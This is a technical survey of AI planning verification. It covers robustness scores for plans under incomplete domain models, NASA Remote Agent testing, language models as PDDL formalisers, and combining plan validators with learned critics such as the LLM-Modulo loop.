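A modeller who isn't sure whether the robot needs a free hand to open the door can mark that precondition as uncertain, instead of requiring it or leaving it out, and calculate how much each plan depends on it.

Kambhampati (2007), in *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses*, argued that in many domains the first bottleneck is getting any domain model, however incomplete. He called for "model-lite" planning, which reduces the work of modelling but may also reduce functionality. Nguyen and colleagues, who gave the example of the faulty gripper, work on a version of this problem in which the modeller can't complete the model but can say where it may be incomplete.

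### Possible preconditions and effects

In an *annotated* domain model, each action has its usual preconditions and effects, plus lists of possible preconditions, possible add effects and possible delete effects. The modeller gives each possible item a probability of being real, with a default of 1/2. Each choice of which possible items are real gives a complete domain model, called a *completion*, so a model with $K$ possible items has $2^K$ completions.

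Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of the completions is the true model and that the items are independent. The probability of a completion $D$ is then a product with one factor for each item, $w$ if the item is real in $D$ and $1-w$ if it isn't, where $w$ is the modeller's probability for that item. The *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds:

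$$R(\pi) = \sum_{D \,:\, \pi \text{ succeeds in } D} \Pr(D).$$

Suppose the parcel model's designer thinks there is a 30% chance that opening the door requires a free hand. There is also a 10% chance that the gripper opens whenever the robot moves, which would leave the parcel in the doorway, in neither room. The first is a possible precondition of "open door", and the second is a possible delete effect of "move" that removes "holding parcel". These two annotations give four completions.

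| Door needs a free hand | Moving drops the parcel | Probability | *Pick up, open door, move to B, drop* | *Open door, pick up, move to B, drop* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.63 | succeeds | succeeds |
| yes | no | 0.27 | fails | succeeds |
| no | yes | 0.07 | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | 0.03 | fails | fails |

The first plan has a robustness of 0.63 and the reordered plan has 0.90. A plain validator using the original file accepts both, so its result gives no reason to prefer either.

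The score is exact given the annotations, but it is no longer a yes or no. The 0.90 expresses how confident the modeller should be in the reordered plan before the first run. It is not a success rate over repeated runs, because this robot either always drops the parcel when it moves or never does. If the plan fails once for that reason, it will fail every time.

A user who needs a verdict can set a threshold, as with a learned verifier's score. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the first plan and accept the reordered one. Unlike a shortfall in a learned verifier's score, the reordered plan's missing 0.10 has a known source. If a test shows that the robot can carry a parcel across the room without dropping it, the plan's robustness rises to 1.

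### What happens after a failed action

Robustness also depends on whether a failed action ends the plan. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate their measure with an example that has three atoms, of which only $p_2$ is true at the start. The goal is $p_3$, and the plan is $a_1, a_2$.

- Action $a_1$ adds $p_2$ and $p_3$, and may require $p_1$.
- Action $a_2$ requires $p_2$, and may add $p_3$ and delete $p_1$.

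The three annotations give eight completions.

| $a_1$ requires $p_1$ | $a_2$ adds $p_3$ | $a_2$ deletes $p_1$ | If a failed action is skipped | If a failed action ends the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | succeeds | fails |
| yes | yes | no | succeeds | fails |
| yes | no | yes | fails | fails |
| yes | no | no | fails | fails |
| no | yes | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| no | yes | no | succeeds | succeeds |
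| no | no | yes | succeeds | succeeds |
| no | no | no | succeeds | succeeds |

If $a_1$ requires $p_1$, it fails because $p_1$ is false at the start. Under the skipping rule, $a_2$ can still run and may supply $p_3$. The plan succeeds in six of the eight equally likely completions, so $R = 3/4$. If the modeller is 90% sure that $a_1$ requires $p_1$, robustness falls to $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$.

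Nguyen (2014) also works out the stricter rule in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models*. Under that rule, the plan fails in the first four completions and $R = 1/2$. With the 90% estimate, $R$ would be only 0.1. The stricter rule can never give a higher score, because a plan with no failed actions runs identically under both rules.

The skipping rule is Bylander's definition of an impossible action, put to a new use. Nguyen and colleagues defend it on practical grounds. Failures are to be expected when the model is incomplete, and a planner can include back-up actions only if one failure doesn't doom the whole plan. For example, the robot could try the door with its hand full and then try again with its hand free:

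*pick up, open door, drop in A, open door, pick up, move to B, drop.*

Under the skipping rule, this plan has a robustness of 0.90. Under the stricter rule, its robustness is 0 because one of the two attempts to open the door must fail. If the robot needs a free hand, the first attempt fails. Otherwise, the second fails because the door is already open.

The skipping rule assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing. That is reasonable for a locked door, but a robot that reaches for the handle while holding a vase may drop the vase. The appropriate rule depends on the robot and its controller, so the choice of rule is another assumption behind the score.

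### The cost of an exact score

Nguyen calculates $R$ by writing a logical formula that is true in exactly the completions where the plan succeeds, then using a program for *weighted model counting*, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to make a formula true. This avoids running a validator on every completion, which would take 1,024 runs for ten annotations and about a billion for thirty. Let $x$ mean that the door needs a free hand and $y$ that moving drops the parcel. The formula for the first parcel plan is "not $x$ and not $y$", with probability $0.7 \times 0.9$. The formula for the reordered plan is "not $y$".

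The formulas can be much more tangled than this. Nguyen proves that calculating robustness is #P-complete, even when every annotation has probability 1/2. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, and its hardest members are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. The proof starts from a list of conditions of the form "$x_i$ or $x_j$" and the task of counting the assignments that satisfy all of them. Each variable becomes an action that may or may not produce a token. Each condition becomes an action that uses up a token and ticks off the condition. For every condition in turn, the plan runs the two actions for its variables and then the action that ticks it off. The plan succeeds exactly when at least one of the two variables in every condition is true, so with $n$ variables

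$$R = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}.$$

Checking whether the plan can succeed at all is easy, because making every variable true satisfies every condition, but counting all the satisfying assignments is hard.

Checking whether a plan has $R = 1$ or $R = 0$ is also easy in general, provided that conditions are positive and a failed action ends the plan. The argument about models that err on the safe side then applies. A plan has $R = 1$ exactly when it is valid in the most pessimistic completion, where all the possible preconditions and deletes are real and none of the possible adds are. It has $R > 0$ exactly when it is valid in the most optimistic one. Two runs of an ordinary validator can therefore identify the plans with $R = 1$ or $R = 0$ without using probabilities. As with Aineto and Scala's pessimistic and optimistic models, the only plans left undecided are those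 that are valid in the optimistic completion but not in the pessimistic one.

### Searching for robust plans

Nguyen and colleagues find robust plans by translating the task into *conformant probabilistic planning*. In this kind of planning, the starting state is uncertain and the planner must find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability, without observing anything on the way. Each annotation becomes a hidden atom that is either true or false from the start and never changes. In the parcel task, "open door" loses its preconditions and gets two conditional effects:

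- if the hidden atom "door needs a free hand" is true, the door is closed and the hand is free, the door opens;
- if the hidden atom is false and the door is closed, the door opens.

In all other cases, nothing happens. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan has robustness of at least $\rho$ exactly when the translated plan reaches the goal with at least that probability. The drawback is that an action with $k$ annotations gets $2^k$ conditional effects.

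Nguyen and colleagues tested the translation with the planner Probabilistic-FF and a 15-minute time limit. In a logistics domain, robots load heavy containers onto trucks, and for each manufacturer there is a 70% chance that none of its robots can do this. Using robots from $k$ manufacturers therefore succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^k$. With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan for a required robustness of 0.3, and about nine minutes to find a 66-action plan for any requirement from 0.4 to 0.8. It used robots from all five manufacturers even for 0.4, where two would have been enough, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. In reply to a reviewer, Nguyen and colleagues added that FF, a classical planner that ignored the annotations, always produced plans with a robustness of 0.3 in this domain.

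In a satellite domain with only five annotations, the planner found no plan with robustness 0.7 in the time allowed, although one existed. It also did poorly when the annotations were placed at random in competition domains, because there were fewer chances to improve a plan by adding actions.

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) avoids the translation and approximates the score. Its planner, DeFault, ends a plan at the first failure and ignores probabilities, so it searches for a plan that fails in as few completions as possible. It estimates this number from the smallest sets of annotations that are enough to break the plan. The first parcel plan has two such sets, the door alone and the gripper alone, while the reordered plan has only the gripper. DeFault ranks plans with fewer of these sets higher and counts the smallest sets first, because a single fault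 breaks the plan in more completions than a combination of two does.

Weber and Bryce tested DeFault on four domains, with up to ten thousand annotations in a task. In 629 cases, a version that counted only single faults found a more robust plan than a version that ignored the annotations, and in 155 it found a less robust one. But it solved 1,075 tasks, while the version that ignored the annotations solved 1,751. A version that counted the failing completions exactly solved 1,005 tasks, with plans similar in quality to those of the single-fault version. POND, a planner for conformant probabilistic planning, solved 232 translated tasks.

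A later planner, PISA, uses lower and upper bounds on robustness. In *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014) report that PISA beat DeFault in both robustness and planning time in most of the domains they tested.

The annotations also help after a failure. Weber and Bryce's Goalie agent carries out DeFault's plans, observes what changes and updates the model. If the robot opens the door with its hand full, Goalie deletes the possible precondition. If nothing changes, it infers that some unmet possible precondition may be real. It plans again once it has established that the plan has failed. On long tasks, Goalie usually needed fewer actions and fewer new plans when it used the annotations in planning, but it often took longer overall because robust plans are slower to find. These tests were simulations, where a failed action does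 little harm, so the trade-off may well be different for a robot carrying a vase.

### Doubtful numbers and missing annotations

One reviewer asked where the probabilities come from. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the modeller must specify them or a program must learn them, as with other probabilistic models. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) extends PISA to use records of past successful plans, which improves the new plans and reduces the modeller's work.

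Sometimes the ranking of two plans doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. If the chance that the door needs a free hand is $q$, the first parcel plan scores $0.9(1-q)$ and the reordered plan scores 0.9, so the reordered plan is better for every $q$ above zero. It succeeds in every completion where the first plan does, and in one more. If one plan depended only on the door and another only on the gripper, the choice between them would depend entirely on the modeller's guesses. The default probability of 1/2 is also a guess. A plan that needs five uncertain details without annotated probabilities to turn out well scores 1/32, even if the modeller thought each problem was unlikely.

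Independence is harder to defend, because a weak gripper might cause the robot both to need a free hand at the door and to drop the parcel on the way. If the robot drops the parcel only when it also needs a free hand at the door, the first plan's robustness is 0.70, not 0.63. If the two problems never occur together, it is 0.60. This range is small, but it widens quickly as annotations are added. For a plan that depends on ten conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, assuming independence gives a robustness of 0.35, while the true value could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

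Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that annotations can be correlated, but they think describing the correlations would require too much knowledge from the modeller to be useful in practice. Their translation could handle correlations in principle, because Probabilistic-FF accepts a starting state described by a Bayesian network, a standard way of representing dependent probabilities. Some correlation is already built in, since one annotation on "move" applies to every pair of rooms.

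The most serious objection is that the modeller may not think of every gap. Anything the modeller doesn't list counts as certain, so $R$ is the probability of success given that the true model is one of the completions. If there is a 20% chance that it isn't, the reordered plan's chance of success is between $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ and $72\% + 20\% = 92\%$. Even a plan with $R = 1$ is then guaranteed only an 80% chance of success. The 20% can't be worked out from the annotated model.

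*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) tries to recover such "unknown unknowns" from records of people carrying out tasks. Its algorithm combines these records with the designer's incomplete model to search for candidate models, assuming that the true one is as simple as possible. It then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across the candidates. Because it draws on behaviour instead of the modeller's list of doubts, it can cover a missing feature that the modeller never considered. But the feature has to affect what people did in the records, so records made only during the day would still miss the caretaker's lock.

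## Where domain models come from and how they are checked

A plan validator takes the domain model as given and examines one action sequence. Checking the model means comparing it with the real system it describes, such as a building or spacecraft. A review by Vaquero, Silva and Beck in ICAPS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling* (2011) places this check before any planning. Plan analysis comes last, and designers may return to their requirements if a plan looks odd.

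*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) uses "validation" for checking whether a model accurately represents what the experts know and want, and "verification" for checking whether a system meets its written requirements. By these definitions, a plan validator does verification.

### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its planner ran on board, and nobody could intervene between planning and execution. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how the team tested the planner. The domain model covered 11 activities, including running the ion engine, turning the spacecraft and operating the camera.

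The model's rules had the form "if the plan contains A, it must also contain B, at a certain time relative to A". A program translated these rules into logic and tested each plan against them. Like VAL, this test can expose a planner that breaks the rules of its own model. But Smith and colleagues saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so they also wrote a smaller set of requirements in logic and had spacecraft experts review an English translation. The program tested the plans against these requirements too.

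If the model implies the requirements and the planner obeys the model, every plan meets the requirements. Smith and colleagues wanted to prove that the model implies the requirements, but they considered this almost certainly undecidable in general, so they tested a sample of plans instead. They also admit that the requirements may be incomplete and that the English may not match the logic, so an expert could approve a sentence whose formula means something else.

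The team described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, such as the start time and the state of the camera. One set of tests changed a single parameter at a time from a standard case, and another covered every pair of parameter values. Together, the tests found 42 of the 51 known bugs that affected the correctness of plans. One bug that the pairwise tests missed depended on the combination of the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn.

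Running and analysing 289 cases took about six working weeks, though the runs themselves took half a day. Updating the tests and tools took the most time, three weeks, mostly because the domain model and other inputs kept changing.

The testers also had to make assumptions about the spacecraft. They assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999). Turns that long could leave the planner unable to find a plan in time. More tests within the assumed range would not have revealed this problem.

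Smith and colleagues call for measures of how much of a domain model a set of tests covers, such as the share of its rules that at least one test uses. Such measures would have helped them choose tests, but can't reveal a missing rule. Tests can use every line of the parcel model without anyone noticing that "open door" should require a free hand.

### Searching a model for faults

A model checker such as NuSMV can check a domain model without a plan, by searching the reachable states for any that violate a stated property. In the parcel task, one property is that the parcel is always in exactly one of room A, room B and the robot's hand. If the author had forgotten to make "pick up" delete "parcel in x", the parcel would be in both room A and the hand after one action, and the model checker would report the violation.

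The missing precondition for "open door" is harder to find this way. The model has eight reachable states, and all eight are reachable in the real building. For example, the robot can stand in room A holding the parcel beside an open door if it opens the door before picking up the parcel. The model also lets it pick up the parcel first and then open the door, which is impossible in the building. Both orders lead to the same state, so no property of single states exposes the error. The author would have to state that the robot never opens the door with its hand full, which is the rule the author forgot.

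*Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, by Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, translates the Remote Agent planner's models for UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with timing, and gives examples of properties to verify. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues separately examined the software around the planner in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. They used the model checker SPIN and found five errors in how parallel processes interact. The developers accepted that testing would not have found them.

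A bug of this kind stopped the flight experiment on the second day, when the Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine because two processes were each waiting for the other. The bug had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* reports that it was identical to one of the five errors but was in a different part of the system. A perfect domain model wouldn't have prevented the failure, because the bug was not in the model.

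Some rules may never be written into the domain model. Cesta and colleagues describe MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express mission. Maintenance periods have to be between two and five orbits apart, but this rule is in the program that builds the plans, not in the domain model. A validator that checked plans only against the model would accept a plan with maintenance on every orbit, if the plan obeyed the other rules.

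### Language models as formalisers

Writing a domain model takes expertise and time, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. A language model used in this way is called a *formaliser*. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A person describes the domain and the task in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the description into PDDL.
3. A classical planner searches for a plan using the generated files.
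4. A validator checks the plan.

Earlier studies usually supplied part of the PDDL. In 2023, for example, Lin Guan and colleagues had a language model write the domain file but gave it much of the problem file. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) asked for both files in full and supplied only the action names and parameters. They used 100 problems in each of four domains and described some of the domains at three levels of naturalness. The most formal descriptions listed every precondition and effect, almost word for word from the PDDL. The most natural ones gave general rules, for example that the robot arm can move only the top block of a stack.

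With the most formal Blocksworld descriptions, GPT-4o's PDDL files led to a plan for 64 of the 100 problems, and 60 of those plans were correct. When it wrote plans directly, 33 were correct. In Mystery Blocksworld, it got 70 correct plans by writing PDDL and none by planning directly. Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters never produced a solvable pair of files, and every model scored close to zero on Barman, a cocktail-mixing domain with 12 actions.

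More natural descriptions gave worse results, partly because they leave out what people take for granted. Anyone who reads that a block is on top of a stack knows that nothing is on that block, but the PDDL file has to record this with the atom "clear". The models often left the atom out. Huang and Zhang also note that a very natural description of picking up a block would not mention that the hand is no longer empty. The person describing the parcel task could easily omit the free hand for the same reason.

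In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one sentence to each task, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." They tested 100 such constraints in Blocksworld and 100 in a domain about finding a coin in a house. The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, whether the language models planned directly or wrote formal models. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, lost around 30%.

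The example shows why one sentence can be hard to formalise. One way to write it in PDDL is to define an atom for "yellow must move next", make every action that moves the red block add it, and forbid all other moves until the yellow block has moved. If even one action lacks this condition, a validator can accept a plan that the sentence forbids.

Standard Blocksworld files have been public for decades, so a language model may be partly recalling them. Renaming everything is only a partial test for this. In Mystery Blocksworld, the formalisers did well when only the names were changed, but their scores fell by two thirds or more when Huang and colleagues also added constraints. Results on standard domains therefore probably overstate how well a language model would describe a building that nobody has modelled before.

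The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether formalising is worthwhile. GPT-4o did much better as a formaliser than as a planner, whereas the newer reasoning models in the 2025 study did better overall when they planned directly. Similarly, GPT-5 judged plans less accurately when it first had to write a formal model. Later language models may well score higher at both formalising and planning, so the kinds of error found in these studies will probably stay relevant for longer than the percentages.

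### Errors of syntax and errors of meaning

Some open models repeatedly wrote the keyword "preconditions" where PDDL requires "precondition". A parser rejects such a file immediately, and a language model can use the error message to correct it. Huang and colleagues allowed up to three correction attempts, and the remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning.

A file with a semantic error is well-formed PDDL that describes a different world from the one intended. In Huang and Zhang's examples, lifting a block off a stack doesn't make the block below it clear, or the two blocks in the preconditions of "stack" are swapped. GPT-4o's most common errors were false initial facts or the wrong goal in the problem file, although this file looks easier to write than the domain file.

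Planning tools reveal some of these errors indirectly. If "open door" doesn't add "door open", the planner reports that the parcel can't be delivered, and a user who knows otherwise will suspect the file. If "move" doesn't require an open door, the planner returns *pick up, move to B, drop* and reports no problem. A planner that searches for the shortest plan will always return this one, because it skips the step of opening the door.

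With positive conditions, only errors that make a model too strict can turn a solvable task into an unsolvable one. A developer who keeps asking the language model for new files until the planner finds a plan therefore discards many files that are too strict but keeps those that are too lenient, which are the ones that cause false acceptances. The problem is worse when the task really is impossible, because only a wrong file can end the loop. The 2025 study includes some such tasks, including one that requires a stack of two blocks but forbids any stack higher than one.

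### When planner and validator share a model

Suppose a language model writes the parcel domain and leaves out the free hand, and VAL reads the same file as the planner. VAL would accept the planner's output whatever the file contained, as long as both programs work correctly. If $R$ means that the model is right and $V$ that the validator accepts the plan, then $\Pr(V \mid R) = \Pr(V \mid \text{not } R) = 1$, and so

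$$\Pr(R \mid V) = \frac{\Pr(V \mid R)\,\Pr(R)}{\Pr(V)} = \Pr(R).$$

When a correct planner and a correct validator use the same model, the validator's acceptance of a plan is no evidence that the model is right. Validation can still catch bugs in the planner, as the Remote Agent team's check against the model's own rules did.

Huang and Zhang ran VAL on reference files that the language model had never seen. If they had used GPT-4o's own files, a correct validator would have accepted all 64 plans, including the four wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, often had a much larger gap between plans found and correct plans.

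Scoring a plan against a reference doesn't fully test the generated model either. If the planner returns *open door, pick up, move to B, drop*, the plan passes even though the model still lacks the free hand. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can produce a correct plan, but they call the rate negligible after finding no such case in the 20 samples they examined. If 20 was the total, that claim is too strong, because the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence.

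### Evidence from outside the model

A generated model can be checked against a *reference domain* by comparing which actions each allows in corresponding states and where those actions lead. Comparing the text of the two files isn't enough, since one author may write "door closed" where another writes "not door open". In the parcel task, the comparison reveals the missing precondition when it reaches the state after "pick up". Anyone who has a reliable reference for their own building doesn't need a generated model, so reference domains mostly show how good a formaliser is on average in domains that people have already modelled, and even there the reference can be wrong.

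*Test plans with known outcomes* require only someone who knows whether each plan would work. A model is too strict if it rejects a plan that should work, and too lenient if it accepts one that should fail. Each failing plan should contain only one mistake, which somebody has to think of. *Pick up, open door, move to B, drop* is a good test for the missing free-hand condition because nothing else is wrong with it. *Pick up, move to B, open door, drop* also fails in the real building, but the faulty model rejects it anyway because the door is closed when the robot tries to move. A model can pass all the tests and still differ from the true one, as Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's repair experiments showed.

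*Execution traces* are records of what happened when the robot acted, so they don't depend on anyone's description of the building. Under strict assumptions, they are enough to learn a model that never allows a plan that will fail. The traces contain no information about actions the robot never tried or conditions that never varied.

*Human review* can add knowledge missing from both the file and the original description. A reviewer who has watched the robot struggle with a door handle may ask whether opening the door requires a free hand. But reviewers easily take for granted common-sense facts that the file omits, just as the person who wrote the description did. Reading PDDL also takes training. The Remote Agent team avoided that problem by showing the experts English translations, though these could contain errors.

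A *second formalisation* lets a program compare two descriptions of the same domain. The Remote Agent's requirements were a partial second formalisation. Suppose each of two authors has a 10% chance of overlooking the free hand. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it 1% of the time. In 18% of cases only one does, so the two files disagree and someone can investigate. If both authors work from a text that doesn't mention the free hand, they may both leave it out nearly every time. Asking the same language model to translate the same text twice is therefore a weak check for missing information, though it can catch occasional slips such as swapped parameters.

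### Repairing a model from execution

A program can compare each simulated state with what the sensors report and suggest a correction wherever they differ.

| According to the model | What happens | Suggested correction |
|---|---|---|
| The action is possible | It fails | Add a precondition |
| The action is impossible | It works | Remove an unmet precondition |
| An atom becomes true | It stays false | Remove the add effect |
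| An atom becomes false | It stays true | Remove the delete effect |
| An atom stays false | It becomes true | Add an add effect |
| An atom stays true | It becomes false | Add a delete effect |

To get evidence for the second row, someone has to try an action that the model forbids. When several corrections could explain a failure, a person or a language model can suggest the most plausible one, and a new trial can test it.

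Every correction in the table also assumes that the model caused the difference. That assumption is risky, and it would have been wrong twice during the Remote Agent's flight. The engine kept running on the second day because of the deadlock in the execution software. In a second, shorter experiment later that week, the Remote Agent aborted the engine's start-up because some supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state. The Remote Agent's record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, though this turned out to be harmless. A program that applied the table automatically might have concluded that the command to start the engine lacked a precondition, and added one to a model that wasn't to blame.

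The input files can differ too. The planner built its first plan in flight differently from those in the ground tests. This worried the team until they found that the spacecraft had a different file of asteroid goals from the one they had tested with, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

Even when a correction is well-founded, the evidence collected for the old version may not hold for the new one. Before the flight, a board of senior team members considered 66 proposed changes to the Remote Agent's software and rejected 18, often preferring to avoid a known bug by restricting the experiment. The team had a patch for the deadlock ready within a day or so, but the project's managers judged that it had not been tested enough, and the second experiment flew without it.

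## Using validators and learned critics together

A plan validator checks a plan only against the domain model. A learned critic can judge what the model leaves out, but without a guarantee. Several systems therefore use both, and how well this works depends on whether the validator and critic make the same mistakes.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a combination of this kind in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo. It works in six steps.

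1. The user describes the task, and a language model may help fill gaps in the description.
2. The language model writes a candidate plan.
3. Translators, which may also be language models, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
4. *Hard critics* check whether the plan is correct. VAL can do this for a PDDL task, and a simulator or a set of unit tests can do it elsewhere.
5. *Soft critics* judge style, people's preferences and whether the plan would make sense to an observer. A language model may do this job.
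6. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.

The loop ends when all the hard critics accept a plan or the attempts run out.

An expert builds the domain model once per domain, with suggestions from a language model, and the user clarifies the task once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop itself because repeated prompting would take too much of a person's time, and because someone who already knows the answer may steer the language model towards it without noticing.

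Only the hard critics' part of the verdict carries a guarantee. If the domain model allows the robot to throw the parcel with the glass vase into room B, VAL accepts that plan, and a soft critic has to catch the danger to the vase. If that critic misses it, the vase breaks even though VAL was right that the plan is valid under the domain model.

The translators are also part of the trusted base. If a language model mistranslates a plan, VAL checks a different plan from the one the user reads. A syntax check won't reveal this, but the system can avoid the problem by executing the translated plan instead of the original.

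The loop is not guaranteed to find a plan, because its success depends on what the language model proposes. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner may need orders of magnitude less computation than the loop on tasks it can handle. They intend the loop for tasks that no single planner can express in full but for which people can write separate checks.

### Results on travel and scheduling

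Travel planning is such a task. A first case study, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), turned the constraints of the TravelPlanner benchmark into critics. These constraints included the user's budget and common-sense rules such as visiting a variety of attractions. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best prompting methods solved 0.7% of the tasks, and the LLM-Modulo loop solved about six times as many.

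*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with stronger models and added three scheduling tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one prompt and with up to ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o, one prompt | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
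| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free time in calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, so the loop had access to the scoring criteria while it worked, but the single prompt didn't. The results show how often a language model can satisfy an existing checker, not how hard it is to write a good checker for a new task or whether the trips would go smoothly.

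On TravelPlanner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still found no acceptable plan for three quarters of the 180 requests, though a traveller would at least know that those had failed.

The guarantee depends heavily on the critics. The calendar benchmark originally compared each answer with a single reference solution, although some problems had several. Gundawar and colleagues had to correct the scoring program so that it wouldn't reject valid meeting times. In the task about meeting friends, the aim is to meet as many as possible, but the critic they describe checks only that each meeting is feasible, so it would accept a plan to meet one friend when five were available.

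Changing how the system searched for plans also raised scores. In one experiment, the system removed options that a critic had already ruled out, such as a flat with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score from 21.1% to 36.1%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several solutions at a time raised its calendar score from 61.6% to 87.4%.

Gundawar and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo write the critics. After small fixes, these worked as well as the originals. But the prompt stated what each critic should check, so for a new task someone has to work that out first.

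### What happens to the errors

Suppose a system runs a plan only if both a validator and a learned critic accept it. Count a plan as correct if it would work in the real building and satisfy the person who asked for it. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the validator's rates of false acceptance and false rejection by this standard, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ the critic's. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are

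$$a = a_1 a_2, \qquad b = 1 - (1-b_1)(1-b_2).$$

False acceptance rates multiply, because a bad plan has to pass both checks. False rejections accumulate, because either checker can stop a good plan.

Suppose the validator accepts $a_1 = 5\%$ of incorrect plans and rejects $b_1 = 2\%$ of correct ones, while the critic accepts $a_2 = 10\%$ of incorrect plans and rejects $b_2 = 10\%$ of correct ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to accept a plan gives a false acceptance rate of 0.5% and a false rejection rate of 11.8%. If 10% of the candidate plans are correct, 31% of accepted plans would fail with the validator alone, 50% with the critic alone, and 4.9% with both.

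This large gain depends on independence. If the critic also accepts a share $c$ of the bad plans that the validator accepts, the combined false acceptance rate is $a_1 c$, whatever the critic's overall rate is.

| Share $c$ of the validator's false acceptances that the critic also accepts | Combined false acceptance rate | Accepted plans that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent) | 0.5% | 4.9% |
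| 50% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 100% | 5% | 34% |

In the last row, the system does slightly worse than the validator alone, because the critic stops good plans and catches no bad ones.

So a critic's accuracy on ordinary test plans is a poor measure of how much it adds to a validator. Most test sets contain plans with impossible actions or missed goals, which the validator catches anyway. The critic has to catch plans that break unwritten rules, and a developer can measure $c$ only by testing the critic on bad plans that the validator has accepted. A high $c$ is likely if the critic's prompt contains the same incomplete description as the domain file, or if the critic is the same language model that wrote the file. Repeated attempts make $c$ matter more, since the loop continues until both checkers accept a plan.

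A system could instead accept a plan when either checker does. If the checkers' errors are independent, this reduces false rejections to 0.2% but raises false acceptances to 14.5%, so it is suitable only as a first filter. A system could also send a person the plans that the validator accepts but the critic rejects. In the example, that is about 5 of every 100 candidates, and one of the five is a good plan.

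### Checking each action before it happens

An agent that chooses one action at a time may have no complete plan to validate. A validator can still check each proposed action's preconditions in the current state and block the action if they don't hold.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often such a gate would be needed. Four language models worked from ordinary-language descriptions of 50 tasks, with the PDDL model of each task hidden from them. They either wrote whole plans or acted step by step, using tools for inspecting or changing the state. A single impossible action ended the attempt.

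The best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks by writing a whole plan, but the best agent solved only 40%. Ignoring preconditions was the most common failure in both settings. It occurred in 89% of failed plans and ended 84% of the agents' failed attempts. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although they had been advised to check when unsure.

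Adding a learned critic, a second call to the same language model that reviewed each proposed action, didn't help. Impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it, while attempts that ran out of time rose from 0.6% to 15%. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state, so it unsurprisingly shared the agent's mistakes.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator gate, which would have turned each of these fatal errors into a message the agent could respond to. They didn't test one, so it is unclear how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with it. They ran each configuration once, using older models without built-in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and newer models may ignore fewer preconditions.

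A gate also has less information than a validator with a full plan. It would let the robot throw the vase, because throwing is possible in that state. And if the domain model doesn't require a free hand for opening the door, the gate will let the one-handed robot try to open it with its hand full.

### A validator as one piece of evidence

A validator's verdict can inform a probabilistic model instead of acting as a veto. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) used VAL this way. Pairs of people discussed by text chat how to send robots and medical crews into a building after a radioactive leak, and a program had to work out which plan they had agreed on. People contradicted and corrected themselves, and 19% of the actions they mentioned didn't end up in the final plan.

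Before taking the conversation into account, the program gave each possible plan a weight:

$$p(\text{plan}) \propto \begin{cases} e^{\alpha} & \text{if VAL accepts the plan} \\ 1 & \text{if VAL rejects it.} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a valid plan starts with about 22,000 times the weight of an invalid one. An invalid plan can still end up with more weight if the conversation favours it strongly enough.

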